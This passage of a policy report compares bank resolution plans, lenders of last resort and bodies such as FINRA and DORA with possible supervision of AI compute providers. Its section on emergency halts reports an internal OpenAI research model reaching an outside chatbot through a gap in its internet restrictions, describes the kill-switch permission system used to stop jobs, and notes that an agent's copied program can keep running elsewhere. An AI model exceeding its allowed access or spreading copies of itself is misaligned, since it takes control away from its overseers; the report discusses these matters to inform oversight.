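Some firms will fail even if they do well in tests. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have required large banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. A plan explains which parts of the bank the authorities could sell or close, how customers would keep access to their money and who would bear the losses. The aim is to let a bank fail without stopping payments or making taxpayers rescue its owners.

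The failure of Credit Suisse, whose assets were worth about 70% of Switzerland's annual output, was hard to manage. When the bank collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to its rival UBS, and holders of one class of its bonds lost their entire investment. Other large banks did not fail as a result. But the sale depended on a competitor big enough to take over the business and on large emergency loans from the Swiss central bank.

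An access provider's plan would start with moving its customers to another supplier. It should list each customer's models, software, data and backup supplier, and both companies should practise the transfer. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days, so an essential customer may need to keep an up-to-date copy elsewhere. API customers have less data to move but may need weeks to check that a different model works safely in their product. Customers who have adapted a model on the provider's servers could lose that version.

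The plan should also cover custody of the model's weights. An administrator who winds up a bankrupt company normally tries to get the best price for its assets, and the best offer for a powerful model might come from a buyer with poor security. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they would fit on a portable drive. An independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy, with the key split so that any two of the company, the custodian and the supervisor could unlock it together. The company would also need a list of all other copies so the administrator could secure or delete them.

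If nobody takes over the service, the provider should withdraw access in stages. It might stop admitting customers immediately, end ordinary accounts after 30 days and keep essential services running for 90. If this costs $1 million a day for the first 30 days and $500,000 a day after that, the provider needs $60 million that its creditors can't claim. Access to a model that turns out to be dangerous would have to end much faster, so the plan should include a separate emergency procedure.

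### Emergency halts

OpenAI learned in September 2026 that its procedure for stopping a model was too slow. An internal research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff, unsure whether to stop it, shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

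OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that in November the company introduced a central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission. To stop the job, a monitoring system withdraws the permission, and the software then rejects further requests. This doesn't depend on the job's own code. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

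The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false or pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The process could therefore take an hour. Eliminating the 35-second step would hardly matter in such a case, but regular drills might shorten the decision.

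If OpenAI's Control Room breaks, it blocks all output from the company's research models. This is sensible for research, where an interruption mostly wastes time and money. In a public service, the same design would let one software fault cut off every hospital that uses the model. A provider could instead let essential services continue briefly on their last valid permission while immediately blocking new customers and risky tools. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research, and the company has separate tools for taking down public models.

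Stopping an agent can't undo what it has already done. If the agent has copied a program to another company's computer, that program keeps running.

### No lender of last resort for compute

When depositors panic, a central bank can act as lender of last resort by lending to a sound bank that is short of cash. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of good loans and owes depositors $90 billion, but has only $10 billion in cash. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank would have to sell its loans at a loss, perhaps for less than it owes. The central bank can create $80 billion of new money the same day, lend it against the loans and get it back as borrowers repay. Often it doesn't have to lend that much, because depositors who know the money is available have less reason to withdraw theirs.

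No authority can create chips in this way. If 25 points of AI work have no chips to run on come Monday, making and installing more would take months, and money would mostly change who gets the existing ones. Pausing research would free some chips, but the government would only be reallocating a limited stock.

A promise of compute could still prevent a shortage caused by hoarding. Suppose 100 customers each need ten chips and there are exactly 1,000. If they fear a shortage and each tries to reserve 15, demand rises to 1,500 and the shortage becomes real. Guaranteeing each customer ten could stop the hoarding, much as deposit insurance discourages bank runs. The guarantee would not help if 300 of the chips had stopped working, because only 700 would be left to meet a need for 1,000.

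A copied model is an even harder problem, because no payment can recall it. If 1,000 people download a model and a court makes 999 of them delete it, the remaining person can make another 999 copies by the end of the day. The response has to be defences against what the model can do, such as fixes or medical supplies.

Financial failures are the exception. A government can lend money to a bankrupt cloud provider to keep its servers running while customers move, if it decides in advance which providers qualify and on what terms. Without such a promise, customers may rush to leave a weak provider and cause its collapse.

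How much of a stress test a supervisor should publish depends partly on whether replacement capacity is ready. In 2009, American officials could name the banks that failed the test because the Treasury stood ready to supply the capital they lacked. If a compute supervisor named a weak provider before arranging any replacement capacity, customers might leave for rivals that had no room for them, and attackers would learn which provider to target. The supervisor could instead publish the total shortfall, tell each provider its own result and give essential customers time to arrange a backup. Once that backup worked, publishing the names would be safer and would put more pressure on providers that had not fixed their problems.

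## Choosing who supervises and with what powers

Whoever runs a stress test must be able to demand data from providers and act on the results. No public body can do this for compute in general, but several kinds of organisation already do part of it.

### What each candidate can see and do

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | Chip exports and some users of foreign data centres | Refuse a licence or attach conditions | Little control over domestic customers |
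| AI safety or standards institute | Models that developers submit for testing | Usually nothing | Depends on companies' cooperation |
| Financial authority | Critical suppliers' services to financial firms | Tests, reports and improvements | Can't act for other customers |
| Industry body under public supervision | Whatever its members must disclose | Fines, suspensions and new rules | Would need a new law |
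| Access providers themselves | Their own customers | Refuse or cut off a customer | Lose revenue when they do so |

The Bureau of Industry and Security has the strongest powers of the American candidates for supervisor. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called the government's actions excessive given the safety problems officials had found. Export controls can therefore stop a product, but they give the Bureau little power over an American startup that rents American chips to serve American customers.

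AI safety institutes know more about models but have less power. Mehta notes that CAISI can't even demand incident reports. Institutes also depend on political support. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026). An institute would probably be more useful as the technical adviser to a supervisor with legal powers.

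Access providers could act fastest, because they can close an account without going to court. But competition discourages them from being stricter than their rivals. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) adds that most of the techniques companies use to manage risk were developed to protect a particular person or company rather than society.

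### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Thomas proposes that AI companies write binding rules for one another under government supervision. The proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 members and funds its $1.3 billion budget through industry fees.

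FINRA can change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

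For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and give legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major American lab except xAI. For example, a lab whose model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run more tests before releasing it. If the lab skipped them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the lab, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. Membership would be compulsory, so no lab would lose business by following rules its rivals ignored.

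*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) later added much of the detail. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 FLOP would have to join. The agency would set that threshold, because members might otherwise choose one that suited them. The agency could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.

The idea has gained support from Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan Bessent had helped develop for a body that would report to the SEC. Thomas would rather build the supervising agency out of CAISI, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons. Tabassi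 and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but that choosing the institutional form was never the hard part.

The proposal targets perhaps a dozen leading labs, so it would do little to supervise thousands of newcomers. Even the developer of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would fall below the threshold. The rules would affect small developers mainly through their suppliers. Compute providers would fund the body through a levy and pass the cost on to customers, and developers could deploy open-weight models only if those models were on an approved list.

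Brokers have more in common with access providers than with AI labs. They stand between customers and a market, and FINRA's rules require them to guard against money laundering. A version of FINRA with cloud companies and API sellers as its members could set common standards for customer checks and inspect how each member applied them. FINRA's size suggests such a body could oversee many small providers as well as the large ones.

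### How the EU and UK oversee critical suppliers

European financial authorities already oversee some cloud companies directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. The EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to find suppliers that many firms share. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they then consider how important a supplier is, whether it supports critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. The supplier can object before the authorities make a final decision on whether to designate it as critical.

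In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. One authority leads oversight of each supplier, helped by an examination team that includes national supervisors (EBA, *DORA oversight*). The team examines how the supplier manages risk, and the lead authority recommends improvements.

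The penalties are modest for a large company. The European Union (2022) allows a daily fine of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total, which is 0.5% of its yearly turnover. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their contracts with the supplier, according to SureCloud's *DORA ESA on-site inspection*. This threat is much stronger, but carrying it out could disrupt the banks that DORA protects. By July 2026 the authorities had taken no enforcement action against a designated supplier, according to PwC Legal's *EU supervisors 2025 annual reports* (2026).

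In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties, usually on the recommendation of the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which then oversee them jointly. In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four, which were units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, for a total of nine (Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026)).

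British regulators can require these suppliers to test severe scenarios, report incidents, assess themselves and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026). The regulators can also make rules for an individual supplier, as National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) notes. These powers cover much of what the compute stress tests would need.

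Both regimes protect financial firms rather than the public. A Microsoft company had been under British oversight for four months when Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026 and British hospitals cancelled operations. But that oversight covers only critical services to finance, so it gave the regulators no responsibility for the hospitals. Other customers may still benefit when a cloud company repairs equipment they share with banks.

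Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine British designations. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). After the first designations, the committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

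A government could extend the same method beyond finance. If hospitals and power and water companies also kept registers of their digital suppliers, a supervisor could find out which clouds and AI models these organisations share. It could then designate the suppliers whose failure would do the most harm, even if no bank used them.

### Which powers already exist

Financial supervisors rely on regular reporting, inspections, the designation of important firms and orders to correct problems. Parts of this system already apply to AI and compute.

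| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | Some state duties for leading developers, and export-control records | Incident reports from developers of the most capable models, and information from critical suppliers | Incident reports and self-assessments from critical suppliers |
| Inspection | Mainly under export controls | Examinations of critical suppliers | Expert reviews of critical suppliers |
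| Designation | None for AI or compute | Models with systemic risk, and critical suppliers to finance | Critical suppliers to finance |
| Corrective orders | Mainly licence refusals and conditions | Measures for model developers, and recommendations to critical suppliers | Rules for individual critical suppliers |

US supervisory powers are patchy. Laws in California and New York impose transparency and safety duties on leading developers, according to the Hoover Institution. President Trump's order of June 2026 created a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, but AI companies do not have to take part (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). The Bureau's remote-access rule of November 2026 covers only compute for certain foreign-controlled companies.

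The EU has the broadest powers. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model. But these duties apply to models, so a cloud company that only rents out chips has no equivalent duty to check who uses them. In the UK, financial regulators hold the powers over cloud companies, rather than AISI.

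None of these regimes clearly lets an authority stop a cloud company with inadequate checks from taking on new customers. A compute supervisor would therefore need a new law to impose a growth cap like the one on Wells Fargo. It could begin with voluntary reports and exercises, but the least careful providers would have the most reason to stay out.

Designation would let the supervisor concentrate on the companies that matter most. Mehta proposes a special category for labs whose failure would seriously affect the industry, and would apply the strictest standards to major compute providers as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also favours regulating large AI companies rather than individual models, because the criteria for choosing models can quickly go out of date. The supervisor could designate any compute provider that many essential services depend on and couldn't quickly replace.

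Designation is open to political pressure even in finance. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators, tightened its process for designating important financial firms in 2023, then in 2026 proposed reversing part of that change.

### Capture by industry and abuse by the state

A supervisor might end up serving the companies it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Large firms can lobby its leaders, offer its staff better-paid jobs and supply much of the information it relies on. In September 2026, Bessent warned Congress that capture by large labs would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Mehta would require officials to wait before joining a lab, publicly disclose their private meetings and employ their own technical experts.

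Thomas relies mainly on the design of the industry body's board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new member would need majority support from both groups. The levy on compute would keep any one lab from threatening to withhold its fees. But much of the money would pass through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build AI models themselves or invest in companies that do. Secondments from labs would bring in expertise but also reduce the body's independence somewhat.

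Both sides of the debate over self-regulation can cite FINRA's history. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on governing boards. FINRA created a whistleblower office after failing to stop Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas takes these reforms as evidence that self-regulators can learn from their failures. The Cato Institute is more sceptical and concludes that the clear division between private experts and a public agency may not last.

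Thomas also argues that compliance costs won't protect the leading labs from competition, because their models already cost billions of dollars. This argument is less convincing for a small cloud company, which might need to hire a compliance department before it has many customers. Mehta suggests grants and free compliance software for small organisations.

A government could also misuse detailed reports from every lab to spy on the industry, demand secret access to models or punish companies it dislikes. Mehta would limit by law what the government may do with the reports, allow companies to challenge designations in court and make the system expire unless the legislature renews it. These protections should be in place from the start, because a later government could inherit a voluntary reporting system and make it compulsory.

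Formal independence protects US agencies less than it used to. According to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* allows the president to remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore rely on a private board whose members could be dismissed only by fellow members. This would shield the board from the president but also make a captured board harder to replace.

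### Foreign access, confidential data and speed

Strict rules in one country may send developers to another. Thomas proposes barring American cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign closed models that haven't met American standards. Most companies buy AI through suppliers that a supervisor can inspect, though a determined individual could still reach a foreign website. The ban would have less effect on a developer that rented chips abroad for a product it sold abroad.

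A supervisor may also struggle to control a foreign supplier. DORA covers some American cloud companies through their EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the authorities' control could still be limited. If an engineer in Virginia decides how a cloud company's backups work, a subsidiary in Dublin may be unable to change them.

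Providers also hold confidential information about their customers. A supervisor could do most of its work without seeing what customers ask a model, because it mainly needs to know their owners, computing capacity and main suppliers. Mehta likewise excludes user data and model weights from labs' reports. An attacker could use even this limited register to find the cloud that supports the most hospitals. EU authorities check that a foreign regulator protects secrets as well as they do before agreeing to share information with it, and compute supervisors could do the same.

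A harder problem is that designation is slow. It takes about six months in the UK, including three months for the supplier to respond, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. If the cost of a given AI ability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, it falls by a factor of about 3.6 in those six months. A provider could go from unimportant to essential while officials are reviewing it.

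*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* uses finance as a model for supervising companies continuously rather than at fixed intervals. For compute, quarterly reports would be enough for facts that change slowly, such as who owns a provider. But a provider should report a serious incident the same day, and should report a sudden tenfold increase in one customer's use within a week. The supervisor would also need the power to impose a temporary restriction immediately and hear the provider's objections afterwards. Rules could change quickly if minor updates took effect on publication, as they do at FINRA.

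### Antitrust law and joint limits

Access providers might want to agree on common limits so that none loses customers by acting alone. This is legally risky because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If four cloud companies agreed to admit only 150 large customers each per quarter, they would be restricting supply, which could raise prices, even if their aim was safety.

Public statements can also expose companies to lawsuits. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The lawsuit gives companies a reason to be cautious, though it doesn't establish that such statements are illegal. Amodei had asked the government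 for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for a narrow activity such as sharing evidence of fraudulent accounts. It would offer less protection to companies that agreed to limit their growth, because courts can disagree with a regulator's interpretation of the law.

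Thomas favours an antitrust exemption in the law that creates the industry body. FINRA already works this way, which lets rival brokers agree on standards of conduct. Until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary safety agreement that would be exempt. For growth caps, a simpler solution is for the supervisor to set them, because each provider would then be following a public order instead of an agreement with its competitors.

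### Common standards, national supervisors

In banking, the Basel Committee agrees on common standards, and national authorities such as the Federal Reserve, rather than a world regulator, write them into rules and apply them to their own banks. Mehta proposes the same arrangement for AI, with the EU's AI Office, AISI and their American counterpart using a common form for reports and recognising one another's work. If the United States, the EU and one other major power agreed on basic standards, developers would have less to gain by moving to avoid them.

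American participation would matter most for compute, because American companies own most of the world's supply. But allies may be reluctant to accept international standards set by an industry-funded American body, as noted in a discussion on Lawfare. Agreement with China would be harder still. The United States is restricting Chinese companies' access to chips, and Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

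Thomas sees more promise in a suggestion from Google that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. For customer checks, this would work only if every country enforced them properly. Otherwise, a developer that one country refused could get approval in the least careful country and use it everywhere else. Compute supervisors would also start with almost no reports, whereas banking supervisors had decades of them before they could measure the links between large banks.

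Less ambitious cooperation has already begun. British and EU financial authorities have agreed to share information about critical suppliers. In June 2026 the FSB published draft practices for financial firms that use AI, including having a person approve large transactions made by AI agents, according to Reuters (2026). The practices are not binding and don't cover the supply of compute. A similar agreement for compute could start by setting common ways to count chip-hours, identify a customer's owners and describe an incident. Supervisors would then be able to compare their records even if they disagreed about caps.
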